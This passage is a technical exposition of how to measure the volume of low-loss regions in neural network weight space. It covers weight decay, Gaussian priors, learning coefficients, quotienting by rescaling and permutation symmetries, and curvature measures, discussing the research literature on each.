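The orderings amount to 63% of the KL divergence in this network but less than 0.005% of the exponent for Pythia 31M, mainly because the KL divergence is much smaller per weight than the exponent. Dziugaite and Roy optimized Q to stay as close to the prior as the training error allowed, and the resulting KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats per weight. The estimate for Pythia 31M is about 27 nats per weight.

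## Weight decay and priors: making the total finite

Counting copies correctly only helps if each copy has a finite volume. The usual way to make the volume finite is to use a term proportional to ‖w‖², the squared length of the weight vector. If the term is added to the loss, it acts as a penalty and changes which weights count as low-loss. If it is placed in the exponent of a probability density, it gives a Gaussian prior, which changes how the low-loss region is measured but not which weights are in it.

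If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training data, then minimizing the loss plus κ‖w‖² finds the peak of the Bayesian posterior for a Gaussian prior with variance σ² = 1/(2κ). But the peak is a single point, whereas volume is a property of a set, so choosing weights by posterior density can give a different result from choosing them by volume.

### The penalty and the balanced representative

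If the loss is never negative and the penalized loss, L(w) + κ‖w‖², is at most C, then ‖w‖² is at most C/κ. Any region of bounded penalized loss therefore fits inside a ball around the origin. This works whatever made the original region infinite. The weights on an unused pixel can no longer grow forever, and neither can those of a classifier trained on cross-entropy. For example, adding 0.01w² to the one-weight loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) gives it a minimum at w ≈ 2.8. (Scale-invariant weights are an exception in one respect: their region becomes finite, but the penalized loss has no minimum.)

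In the two-weight network with κ = 0.01, the penalized loss is (w1 w2 − 1)² + 0.01(w1² + w2²). Its minimum where both weights are positive is at w1 = w2 ≈ 0.995. For s = 0.2, the corresponding margin above the minimum is 0.04. The region around this point where the penalized loss stays within that margin spans w1 from about 0.40 to 2.41 and has an area of about 0.57.

This area depends on the penalty strength κ. It is about 1.28 at κ = 0.001 and grows without limit as κ approaches zero. The dependence is much stronger in larger networks. A weight that never affects the loss can move until its own penalty equals the margin, so its range is proportional to 1/√κ. The digit classifier with 100 hidden units has 6,500 weights on unused pixels, and the effect of halving κ on these weights alone multiplies the volume by about 10^978.

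The penalty also breaks the rescaling symmetry, because equivalent weight vectors can have different lengths. Let a be the length of a ReLU unit's incoming weight vector and b the length of its outgoing one. Rescaling the unit by α changes its penalty to

κ(α²a² + b²/α²).

This is smallest at α² = b/a, where it equals 2κab and both vectors have length √(ab). The weight vector at this point is the balanced representative of the orbit. A unit with a = 4 and b = 1, for example, has a squared length of 17. Rescaling it with α = 1/2 makes both lengths 2 and reduces the squared length to 8. If the penalty covers the unit's bias, the bias counts as one of the incoming weights.

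*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb et al., 2026) treats the two-weight network as the simplest case of a linear network with M hidden units. For larger M, the penalty balances each unit but still leaves a sphere of equally good solutions, because rotating the hidden units changes neither the function nor the length of the weight vector. ReLU networks can also have a continuous set of equally good solutions, because a unit can be split into two copies, one with the original weights times √ρ and the other with them times √(1 − ρ). For every ρ between 0 and 1, the two copies together compute the same function as the original unit, and their squared lengths add up to the original's. The penalized loss is therefore flat along some directions even at its minimum, but these flat sets are bounded.

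### Why training may not reach balance

In a deep network, balancing one unit can unbalance its neighbours, because one unit's outgoing weights are another's incoming weights. In a chain of three weights, (4, 1, 0.25), with ReLU units between them, balancing the first hidden unit gives (2, 2, 0.25). Balancing the second then gives (2, 0.71, 0.71), which unbalances the first again. If the two steps are repeated, the weights converge to (1, 1, 1).

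Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, proved that exactly one choice of rescaling factors minimizes the squared length of the weight vector when every unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. They write each factor as an exponential, which turns the squared length into a sum of exponentials. This sum is strictly convex in the exponents and grows without limit as any factor approaches zero or infinity, so it has a single minimum. One could therefore represent each orbit of rescalings by its shortest weight vector.

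Weight decay pushes the weights toward the shortest equivalent weight vector, but training may not reach it. Laurent and colleagues trained many copies of OptuNet, a digit classifier with only 392 weights, for 60 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0002. They calculated this vector for each trained network, and none had reached it. Each network therefore had infinitely many equivalent versions with a lower penalized loss.

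A rough calculation suggests why. The loss is constant along the orbit, so a very small gradient step changes a² and b² by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. Only the decay shrinks the difference, multiplying it by (1 − ηδ)² at each step, where η is the learning rate and δ the decay strength. Laurent and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate that started at 0.04 and halved after epochs 15 and 30. For a plain ReLU unit, decay at these settings would remove only about 36% of the initial difference. Larger steps and noisy gradients also change the balance, so this figure is approximate, but the decay is clearly too weak to balance the network by itself in that time.

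Training two networks with the same weight decay doesn't guarantee that their weights are at comparable points on their orbits, which matters for volume estimates. To compare balanced representatives, one has to calculate them after training.

### The mass of an orbit under a Gaussian prior

A Gaussian prior makes the size of every region finite without moving its boundary, since its total probability is 1. To see how much of this probability an orbit receives, consider a hidden layer with n1 incoming and n2 outgoing weights, and let a and b now be the lengths of the two whole weight vectors. Start with a small patch of weights that crosses the orbit, and rescale it by every positive α. Rescaling multiplies volume by α^(n1 − n2), and the Gaussian density at the rescaled point is proportional to exp(−(α²a² + b²/α²)/(2σ²)). Adding up the contributions gives

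∫₀^∞ α^(n1 − n2) exp(−(α²a² + b²/α²)/(2σ²)) dα/α.

The factor dα/α gives equal weight to equal ratios, such as α from 1 to 2 and α from 2 to 4. Substituting u = α² turns this into a standard integral, whose value is

(b/a)^v K_v(ab/σ²), with v = (n1 − n2)/2.

Here K_v is the modified Bessel function of the second kind, which is positive and falls roughly exponentially when its argument is large. The exponential part is e^(−ab/σ²), the same as the Gaussian density's exponential factor at the balanced representative. The result doesn't depend on the starting point on the orbit. Starting from a point with doubled incoming and halved outgoing weights divides (b/a)^v by 2^(n1 − n2) but multiplies the volume of the patch by the same number.

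In the two-weight network, v is 0, and the probability of the low-loss strip around (1, 1) is

(1/(2πσ²)) ∫ K₀(p/σ²) dp,

where p is the product w1 w2 and runs from 1 − s to 1 + s. For s = 0.2, this gives:

| Variance of the prior, σ² | Probability of the strip |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.003 |

With a prior over the weights, the infinite strip has a finite size, but that size depends on the prior's width. A narrow prior rarely produces weights large enough for a product near 1, and a wide one spreads its probability over much larger products.

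The prior's width can also change which of two regions is more probable. Suppose a loss had two separate low-loss regions with positive weights, one where the product is between 0.9 and 1.1 and another where it is between 2.5 and 3.5. With σ² = 0.25, the first region has about 550 times the probability of the second, but with σ² = 4, the second has twice the probability of the first. Using the initialization distribution as the prior sets the width by convention, and it suits the volume hypothesis because training starts from a sample of that distribution. The result then depends on the initialization as well as the network.

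No finite prior can avoid this by respecting the rescaling symmetry. The strip consists of infinitely many pieces that rescaling turns into one another, so a symmetric prior would have to give them all equal probability, and their total would be zero or infinite. Kobialka and colleagues give a density proportional to 1/(w1 w2) as the prior that matches the symmetry, and its total is infinite.

The prior and the penalty also favour different points on the same orbit. The penalty is smallest where a² = b². The integrand above is largest where

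α²a² − b²/α² = σ²(n1 − n2),

because longer incoming weights have more volume around them when n1 is larger than n2. Kobialka and colleagues proved that the same relation holds on average over the posterior for each pair of neighbouring layers in a ReLU network without biases. For the digit classifier, with 78,400 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, a prior with σ² = 0.01 makes the average squared length of the first layer exceed that of the second by 774. At the minimum of the penalized loss, the two would be equal. A typical sample from the posterior is therefore far from the balanced representative, even though the posterior density along the orbit is highest there.

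Flat directions are much less of a problem for a prior than for a penalty. A weight that never affects the loss can take any value, and the prior assigns those values a total probability of 1, whatever σ is. The 6,500 weights on unused pixels therefore leave the probability of the low-loss region unchanged.

### Estimating a Gaussian volume

To avoid infinite Lebesgue volumes, Scherlis and Belrose measure neighbourhoods with a Gaussian prior. Their estimator still follows random straight lines from the trained weights θ until the network's behaviour changes too much. For a direction u with boundary distance r(u), the Lebesgue calculation uses r(u)ⁿ/n, which is infinite if the line never reaches a boundary. The Gaussian version replaces it with

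∫₀^r(u) ρ(θ + ru) r^(n−1) dr,

where ρ is the density of the initialization distribution and r is the distance along the line. Averaging over directions and multiplying by the surface area of the unit sphere gives the probability of the star-shaped neighbourhood.

The factor r^(n−1) grows with distance while ρ shrinks, so their product has a sharp peak. For a line perpendicular to θ, the peak is at a distance of about σ√n, which is 20 for a million weights and σ = 0.02. Extending the line far beyond the peak adds almost nothing, so its contribution is finite even if the low-loss region has no boundary in that direction.

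Scherlis and Belrose define the neighbourhood by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between predictions instead of by the training loss, which would also admit networks that behave differently from the trained one but do equally well. The KL divergence needs no correct labels and is always smallest at the trained weights, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum of the loss. They applied the method to three networks:

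| Network | Number of weights | Data for comparing predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier of handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| Version of the image classifier ConvNeXt Atto | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M language model | About 30 million | 20 texts with 10,926 tokens |

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, which they compare to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The estimated probability fell throughout training, steeply at first and then more smoothly. They had predicted this because the negative logarithm of the probability measures how much information it takes to specify the network's behaviour.

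Scherlis and Belrose's main test of the volume hypothesis used the image classifier. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another with extra images, as Huang and colleagues had done. At the end of training the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. This was also true when they compared predictions only on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. But for much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its losses on the validation and poison images diverged. They say this is because poisoning slows learning at first and only later causes overfitting.

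These estimates, like those of Lebesgue volume, are likely to be far too small, but large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimator is correct on average and never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 1 in 10^m. One can therefore choose between sampling methods by taking the one that gives the largest estimate. In the small classifier, sampling directions using only the diagonal of the Hessian did much better than sampling them uniformly, while using the full Hessian surprisingly made little difference.

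But lower bounds on two volumes don't prove which volume is larger. If the method misses more of the poisoned network's volume than of the normal one's, the ranking could be wrong. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The result therefore supports the volume hypothesis only weakly.

Weight size is another possible source of error, because the Gaussian density at θ decreases with the length of θ. If two networks tolerate the same changes to their weights, the one with the longer weight vector has the smaller Gaussian volume.

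### Rescaled copies still get different local volumes

Under a Gaussian prior, the whole strip in the two-weight network has one probability, which is the same for (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) because both points lie in the strip. The star-shaped neighbourhoods of these points are different sets, though Fan and colleagues showed that they have the same Lebesgue area. With s = 0.2, their probabilities under a standard Gaussian are about 0.026 and 0.009, and the probability around (10, 0.1) is below 0.00001. In this example, replacing Lebesgue area with a Gaussian makes the local measurement depend on the representative.

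When the two layers have different numbers of weights, a rescaling that increases Lebesgue volume can reduce Gaussian probability. Multiplying the first layer of the digit classifier by 1.01 and dividing the second by 1.01 multiplies any Lebesgue volume by about 10^334. But if each layer's squared length is σ² times its number of weights, as it typically is at initialization, the first layer's extra length reduces the Gaussian density by an even larger factor. For a neighbourhood so small that the density hardly varies across it, the probability falls by a factor of about 2,700.

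The effects nearly cancel because these lengths satisfy the relation that maximizes the integrand, so a small rescaling in either direction changes little. A larger rescaling, by a factor of 1.35, lowers the probability by about 3,800 orders of magnitude, while it raises the Lebesgue volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude. The Gaussian measure therefore makes small differences in balance less harmful in this case, but it doesn't remove the need to choose a representative.

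### What does not depend on the prior

One property of the volume is the same for every smooth prior that is positive at the solution, namely how fast the volume shrinks as the margin ε approaches zero. In singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m = 1, halving ε adds λ bits to the number needed to specify the low-loss weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a local version by counting only weights inside a small ball around one minimum.

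For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, every width is proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. Flat directions make λ smaller. The two-weight strip is flat along the orbit, and its width across the orbit is proportional to s = √ε, so λ = 1/2 at every solution. A Gaussian prior changes the constant but not the exponent. The probability of the strip is about 0.014√ε for σ² = 0.25, 0.134√ε for σ² = 1 and 0.123√ε for σ² = 4. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) therefore includes a positive prior in the definition of V(ε).

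The multiplicity matters where sets of solutions cross. If the correct output of the two-weight network were always 0, the loss would be (w1 w2)² and the solutions would be the two axes. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss area would be 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The exponent would still be 1/2, but the logarithm would make m = 2.

Rescaling doesn't change the exponent λ either. Lau and colleagues proved this for any smooth, invertible change of the weights that preserves the loss. Near a solution, such a change multiplies volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which can alter c but not λ. They point out that the volume at a fixed ε can change.

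*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives λ ln n as the leading term of a model's complexity for n training examples, and λ/n as the leading term of its generalization error in Bayesian learning. Neither result covers SGD. Lau and colleagues warn that a small λ doesn't imply a simple function. They construct a one-weight model in which a random lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity function has λ = 1/2.

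To estimate λ, they draw weights near the solution and measure how much the loss rises on average, using a Gaussian pull to keep the samples close. The estimates agreed with known values in linear networks of up to 100 million weights. In an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. But the Gaussian pull is equally strong in all directions, and rescaling the weights doesn't preserve this, so in practice the estimate can still differ between equivalent weights.

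The theory also avoids infinite volume by assuming a compact parameter space, meaning that the allowed weights form a bounded set that includes its boundary. Lau and colleagues make this assumption, as does *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026). On the whole plane, the two-weight strip has infinite Lebesgue area for every ε, so the area does not shrink with ε and there is no exponent to measure.

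A Gaussian prior can't always replace this assumption. The cross-entropy loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) approaches its lower bound of 0 only as w goes to infinity. Under a standard Gaussian, the probability of a loss below 0.01 is about 2 in a million, and the probability of a loss below 0.0001 is about 2 in 10^20. As ε shrinks, the probability of a loss below ε falls faster than any power of ε, so no learning coefficient describes it.

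The margins that researchers use can also be far from the limit of small ε. Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent of about n/2 for Pythia 31M, which is the value for a bowl without flat directions and is higher than estimates of the learning coefficient in trained networks. They suggest that the KL divergence has fewer flat directions than the training loss, or that the Gaussian prior limits how much the flat directions contribute.

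### Comparing dimensions instead of volumes

A simpler proposal is to compare the dimensions of the solution sets. If a network has N weights and one output, each training example usually removes one dimension by fixing the value of that output, so k examples usually leave a solution set of dimension N − k. The dimension can be higher if the examples impose overlapping constraints. In the two-weight network, the examples x = 1 and x = 2 both require w1 w2 = 1, so the solutions form a curve instead of isolated points. Overlaps can also arise when a network discards information, since two inputs that produce identical activations in some layer impose the same constraint on all later weights.

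The dimension of a solution set doesn't depend on a prior or change under rescaling. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the set, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of those directions. A set with more dimensions then has a smaller λ, so the low-loss region around it has more volume once ε is small enough. Rescaling directions don't affect this comparison, because every solution with all hidden units active has the same number of them.

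The objection is that the widths of the other directions still matter at any practical margin. Suppose solution A has 500 flat directions and 500 others, each of which keeps 10% of the prior's probability. Solution B has 490 flat directions and 510 others, each of which keeps 11%. If these fractions multiply, A has a probability of 10^−500 and B about 10^−489, so B is larger by 11 orders of magnitude despite having fewer flat directions. If every non-flat width shrinks in proportion to √ε, where ε is the margin, A becomes larger than B only when the margin is about 170 times smaller.

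## Quotienting: counting each orbit once

A Gaussian prior makes the volume of a low-loss region finite, but the volume then depends on the width of the prior. One can also remove the infinite factor without a prior by working in the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point, and measuring the set of orbits with low loss. This gives a simple answer for the two-weight network, but for larger networks one must again choose a representative from each orbit.

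### The two-weight strip as width times length

When both weights are positive, the coordinates p = w1 w2 and u = ½ ln(w1/w2) can replace w1 and w2. The product p determines the function, and u gives the position on the orbit. Multiplying w1 by α and dividing w2 by α adds ln α to u and leaves p unchanged. Since w1 = √p eᵘ and w2 = √p e⁻ᵘ, the Jacobian determinant has absolute value 1, so the area element dw1 dw2 equals dp du.

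In these coordinates, the curved strip around (1, 1) is a straight band, with p running from 1 − s to 1 + s and u from minus infinity to infinity. Its area is therefore 2s times an infinite length. Every orbit has the same infinite length, so we can drop that factor and keep 2s, which is 0.4 for s = 0.2. This is the region's quotient volume, and it is the same whether we start from (1, 1) or (3, 1/3).

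The symmetry alone doesn't require measuring the band's width with dp. That choice is natural because dp is what remains of Lebesgue area after removing du, but dp/p also treats all points on an orbit equally. It corresponds to the density 1/(w1 w2), which Kobialka and colleagues matched to the rescaling symmetry. With dp, the region where the product is between 2.5 and 3.5 is 5 times as large as the one where it is between 0.9 and 1.1, but with dp/p it is only 1.7 times as large.

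### When the two sides have different numbers of weights

The two-weight network has one incoming and one outgoing weight, so rescaling preserves area. A ReLU unit with two inputs and one output doesn't have this property. It computes w3 max(0, w1 x1 + w2 x2), and if w3 is positive, the function depends only on the two products q1 = w1 w3 and q2 = w2 w3. With u = −ln w3 as the position on the orbit, the volume dw1 dw2 dw3 becomes

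eᵘ dq1 dq2 du.

The factor eᵘ equals 1/w3, so the volume of a slice across the orbits depends on where one cuts. Suppose the vector (q1, q2) has length 1 at solution A and length 4 at solution B, and the low-loss region covers patches of equal area in (q1, q2) around each. We can compare the solutions by choosing one representative point on every orbit and measuring the volume of a thin slice that starts at these points and extends a fixed small distance in u.

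| Representative | Volume around B divided by volume around A |
|---|---|
| Outgoing weight equal to 1 | 1 |
| Incoming and outgoing weights balanced | 1/2 |
| Incoming weight vector of length 1 | 1/4 |

All three rules count each orbit once, but A and B have equal volume under only some of them. Multiplying Lebesgue volume by w3 would cancel the factor eᵘ, but multiplying the result by any positive function of q1 and q2 gives another measure that is invariant under the symmetry.

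The disagreement grows with the difference between the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose a unit has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, and let a and b be the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Switching from the representative with a = 1 to the balanced one multiplies the volume by (ab)^387. If ab is 1 in one solution and 4 in another, making this switch for just this unit changes the ratio of their volumes by 233 orders of magnitude.

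Permutations don't cause this problem, because reordering units leaves distances and volumes in weight space unchanged. For a layer of m units, dividing the total volume by m! counts each typical solution once.

Points with repeated units are an exception. They have zero volume, so they don't affect this division, but they do matter for curvature. If a loss depends on two numbers and swapping them doesn't change the loss, the quotient space is the plane folded along the diagonal w1 = w2. The fold is an edge, and the usual definition of a Hessian assumes a space without edges.

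Some continuous symmetries are equally harmless. The survey by Zhao and colleagues includes one in softmax, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. Adding the same vector to the weights of every output class changes all the outputs by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The orbits are infinite, but moving along them shifts weight space without stretching it, so every representative gives the same volume.

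### Normalizing and matching trained networks

In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) gave a procedure for taking the quotient in real networks. They start at the first hidden layer and divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector. They then multiply the unit's outgoing weights by that length to keep the network's function the same. For example, a unit with incoming weights (3, 4), bias 10 and outgoing weight 2 gets incoming weights (0.6, 0.8), bias 2 and outgoing weight 10. They repeat this for the next layer, whose incoming weights have already been multiplied by the lengths from the first.

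Rescaling the last layer changes the network's outputs, because no later layer can compensate. But a classifier picks the class with the largest output, and multiplying all outputs by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. Pittorino and colleagues therefore rescale the whole last layer to a fixed length, the square root of the number of outputs. This can change the predicted probabilities, so they study the training error, the share of training examples the network misclassifies, instead of the cross-entropy loss.

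After these steps, each hidden unit's incoming weights lie on a sphere, and so does the last layer as a whole. Without the biases, the weight space is a product of these spheres, so its volume is finite. The product of two circles is a torus, which explains the paper's title.

Comparing two networks also requires matching their units. In each layer, the algorithm reorders the second network's units to maximize the sum of their cosine similarities with the first network's units. Suppose the first network has units (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). In the original order, the similarities are 0.6 and −0.6, for a sum of 0. After a swap, they are both 0.8, for a sum of 1.6, so the algorithm swaps the second network's units along with their outgoing weights.

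Pittorino and colleagues applied this to three kinds of network:

| Network | Hidden layers | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Two layers of 512 units | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Small convolutional network (LeNet) | Convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters, then 500 units | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| VGG16, a deep convolutional network | Standard VGG16 with batch normalization | CIFAR-10 |

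Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained each network in three ways: with ordinary SGD, with a variant that trains five coupled copies to find flatter solutions, and from a deliberately bad starting point that leads to sharp solutions. All the solutions they used had less than 1% training error.

The flatter solutions had lower test error. This result does not depend on the quotient, because the flatness measure adds random noise to each weight in proportion to its size. Rescaling a unit's weights rescales the noise too, so the measured flatness is the same at every point on the orbit.

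Quotienting changed the distances and paths between solutions. After normalization and matching, flatter solutions were consistently closer to each other than sharper ones were. Pittorino and colleagues followed the shortest path on the spheres between pairs of solutions and recorded the highest training error along it as the barrier. Matching the units generally lowered the barrier, while normalization mainly changed the shape of the path, which became flatter near the flatter solution. Barriers were lowest between two flat solutions and highest between two sharp ones.

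For VGG16, a barrier of about 20% training error remained even between flat solutions. Matching may have missed a better reordering, since it fixes the order of one layer before moving to the next and doesn't guarantee the smallest overall distance. Or the solutions may differ in ways no reordering can remove. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A path with one bend avoids the barrier almost completely. Pittorino and colleagues took the midpoint between two matched VGG16 networks, trained it for 300 epochs, and joined the result to both networks. Training error along these paths stayed below 0.1% for every combination of flat and sharp solutions. If the low-loss region allows more error than that, good and bad solutions lie in the same region even in the quotient space, so comparing them by volume requires a local measure.

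They also tested networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, where sign flips replace rescaling. Removing the symmetries lowered the barriers in deep networks of this kind, though large ones remained in a convolutional network. In shallow networks trained on artificial data, matching made little difference, and the barriers shrank mainly as the networks got wider.

Pittorino and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate. It ignores the biases when matching units and measuring distances, and they describe their normalization as one reasonable choice among others. The method also doesn't remove the softmax symmetry. Adding the same vector to the weights of all ten classes leaves every predicted class unchanged but generally moves the network to another point on the last layer's sphere.

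### Curvature across the orbit

A local measure can apply the quotient to small steps from a given weight vector instead of to whole regions. Some steps go along the orbit and leave the function unchanged, while others go across it. For the two-weight network, the direction along the orbit is (w1, −w2). Defining the directions across the orbit requires a metric, a rule that gives lengths to small steps and angles between them. If the metric treats all points on an orbit alike, it also defines lengths on the quotient space, and the Hessian on that space no longer has the zero eigenvalue that rescaling causes.

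Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, use two metrics of this kind. For a small step (d1, d2) in the two-weight network, they define the squared length as either

(d1/w1)² + (d2/w2)² or (d1 w2)² + (d2 w1)².

In both metrics, the step across the orbit changes both weights by the same percentage. For the loss (w1 w2 − 1)², both metrics give a quotient curvature of 4 at (1, 1) and at (3, 1/3), whereas ordinary curvature rises from 4 at the first point to 18.2 at the second.

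The metrics disagree when the solutions compute different functions. If the correct product is 3 instead of 1, the quotient curvature is 36 with the first metric and still 4 with the second. The first metric measures relative changes in the product, which corresponds to the measure dp/p, and the second measures absolute changes, which corresponds to dp. The difference multiplies across pairs of weights. If a network has 1,000 separate pairs, every product is 1 in one solution and 3 in another, and each product can vary by the same small amount, the second metric gives the two regions equal volume. The first makes the region with products near 1 about 10^477 times as large as the other.

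#### From layers to individual units

Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) used an early version of this approach in *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima*, applying the first metric to whole layers. They divided each squared step in a layer by the squared length of that layer's weight vector, then calculated the largest eigenvalue of the quotient Hessian. Rescaling three layers by factors of 100, 30 and 1/3,000 changed this eigenvalue by less than one part in a million.

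They used this measure to test whether training with large batches leads to sharper solutions. The small batches had 256 images, and the large ones had 5,000 for MNIST and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, small and large batches | Largest quotient curvature, small and large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.6%, 96.8% | 0.096, 73,805 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.4%, 97.8% | 0.00006, 4.03 |
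| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 73.2%, 71.5% | 1,790, 28,533 |
| VGG16 type, CIFAR-10 | 75.9%, 68.6% | 68.7, 25,395 |

The large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate in all four cases. Layer rescaling can't explain the differences in curvature, but batch size may not be the only cause, because the large-batch runs also used a learning rate ten times as high. The size of the increase in curvature was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. Curvature rose by a factor of about 770,000 in the first network and 16 in the third, yet both lost just under 2 percentage points of accuracy.

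Even after quotienting, a network trained for longer with cross-entropy can look flatter only because its predictions are more confident. In the one-weight classifier with loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), for example, curvature falls almost in proportion to the loss as w grows.

Rangamani and colleagues corrected for rescaling a whole layer in their experiments, so rescaling a single unit could still have changed the results. They only sketched an extension to single units.

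#### Attention heads

Transformers require quotienting by a larger symmetry group, because the symmetry between an attention head's query and key matrices involves an invertible matrix instead of a single factor. Da Silva and colleagues point out that, in a layer with one full-width head, this symmetry and the similar one for values and outputs make half of the weight dimensions redundant. The fraction falls as the number of heads rises, and is 1/16 for eight heads of one-eighth the width.

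They define sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a given distance in the quotient space. The shortest paths in this space can look curved in the original weights. For example, in the two-weight network with the first metric, the path across the orbit multiplies both weights by the same exponential factor. For attention, they approximate these paths with a formula whose second-order term makes them curve. Leaving that term out gives existing measures of sharpness, which earlier work found to correlate only weakly with generalization in transformers.

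With the extra term, Da Silva and colleagues found a strong correlation for transformers trained on images and on text. This suggests that attention symmetries had obscured a real relationship. But the result supports using a quotient more directly than it supports the volume hypothesis, because worst-case sharpness depends on the direction in which the loss rises most, whereas volume depends on all directions. They also accept that symmetry doesn't determine the metric. For a linear network made of many two-weight pairs, their two metrics give different formulas for sharpness. Near the best fit, one formula depends on the largest product of weights and the other on the distance from the best fit.

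#### When the quotient is smooth

These calculations assume that the quotient is smooth near the solution. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, give conditions for this in networks with one hidden layer. The main condition is that any small weight change that leaves the function unchanged to first order must be along the orbit. This excludes units with zero incoming or outgoing weights and pairs of units that compute the same feature. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, describe a similar smooth quotient for transformers, which also excludes exceptional weights.

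Dong and Cheng use a metric that measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs on the training examples. In the two-weight network, this gives the measure dp up to a constant. The metric avoids an arbitrary choice of representative for each orbit, but it makes distance depend on the data. If the quotient has more dimensions than there are training outputs, some steps have zero length, and the metric can't define a volume in those directions.

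Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, connects quotient curvature to test error. The argument uses squared loss and a network that fits every training example exactly. It defines quotient flatness as the sum of the eigenvalues of the quotient Hessian, so a smaller value means a flatter solution. If SGD with learning rate η and batch size B is stable near the solution, this sum is at most

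2B/η.

A small sum limits how strongly the output responds to changes in the input at the training examples. To turn this into a bound on test error, Miyagawa assumes that most test examples lie close to training examples and that the network is linear around each of them.

The stability condition applies to SGD that takes its steps in the quotient space, but people train networks by taking steps in weight space. Ordinary gradient descent is stable for learning rates below 0.5 at (1, 1) but only below 0.11 at (3, 1/3). Quotient flatness is the same at both points, so it can't predict this difference.

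Miyagawa's experiments are small. In one, a network with 4 inputs and 10 hidden units was trained on 25 examples, and all 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size that met the stability condition also satisfied the bound. In another, with networks of 6 to 40 hidden units, 28 of 32 runs fitted the data, and the test error was below the theoretical limit in all 28. The test points all lay within 0.15 of a training point, which guaranteed one of the assumptions. These experiments check the theorems in cases where their conditions hold, but don't show how often the conditions hold in large networks. Miyagawa also leaves cross-entropy and the edges created by permutations to future work.

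### Building networks with fewer symmetries

One can also design a network without these symmetries instead of dividing them out after training. In 2024, Lim and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. The first holds some of each layer's weights constant during training. Each unit has its own pattern of fixed weights, so the units are no longer interchangeable. The second uses an activation function that mixes the units' values through a fixed matrix, so reordering or rescaling the units usually changes the output.

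Lim and colleagues found that straight paths between separately trained networks of the first kind had much lower barriers than those between standard networks. This is evidence that permutations cause much of the barrier between standard networks. The result did not require matching units, so it avoids the errors of an approximate matching algorithm.

If weights are fixed, however, the volume again depends on which representative is chosen. Fixing w1 at 1 in the two-weight network makes the low-loss region an interval of length 0.4 for w2, but fixing it at 10 reduces the length to 0.04, even though both networks can compute the same functions. Any comparison between networks would therefore have to use the same constants, and even then the result would describe the modified architecture, which may train differently from the original.

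### Symmetries that the quotient misses

Dividing by rescalings and permutations counts each function once only if no other changes to the weights leave the function the same. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick studied these other changes for ReLU networks in their 2023 paper *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*.

For example, suppose a network has one input and two hidden layers of one ReLU unit each, and the second unit has a positive incoming weight and a positive bias b2. The first unit never outputs a negative number, so the input to the second ReLU is always positive and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the second unit's outgoing weight is w3, adding any positive number d to b2 and subtracting w3 d from the output bias doesn't change the function. With w3 = 2, for instance, raising b2 from 1 to 2 and lowering the output bias from 0 to −2 changes no output.

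This change is neither a rescaling nor a permutation. The network has six parameters, and dividing out the two rescalings leaves four dimensions, but the function depends on only three numbers. Normalizing both incoming weights to 1 removes the infinite factor due to rescaling, but the low-loss region still has infinite Lebesgue volume because d can be arbitrarily large.

Adding hidden symmetries to the group can't remove them, because they exist only for some weights. In the example, the shift preserves the function only while b2 stays positive. If b2 becomes negative enough for the second unit to switch off on some inputs, the shift changes the function. Two solutions of the same architecture can therefore have different numbers of hidden symmetries, so the extra volume doesn't cancel when one compares them.

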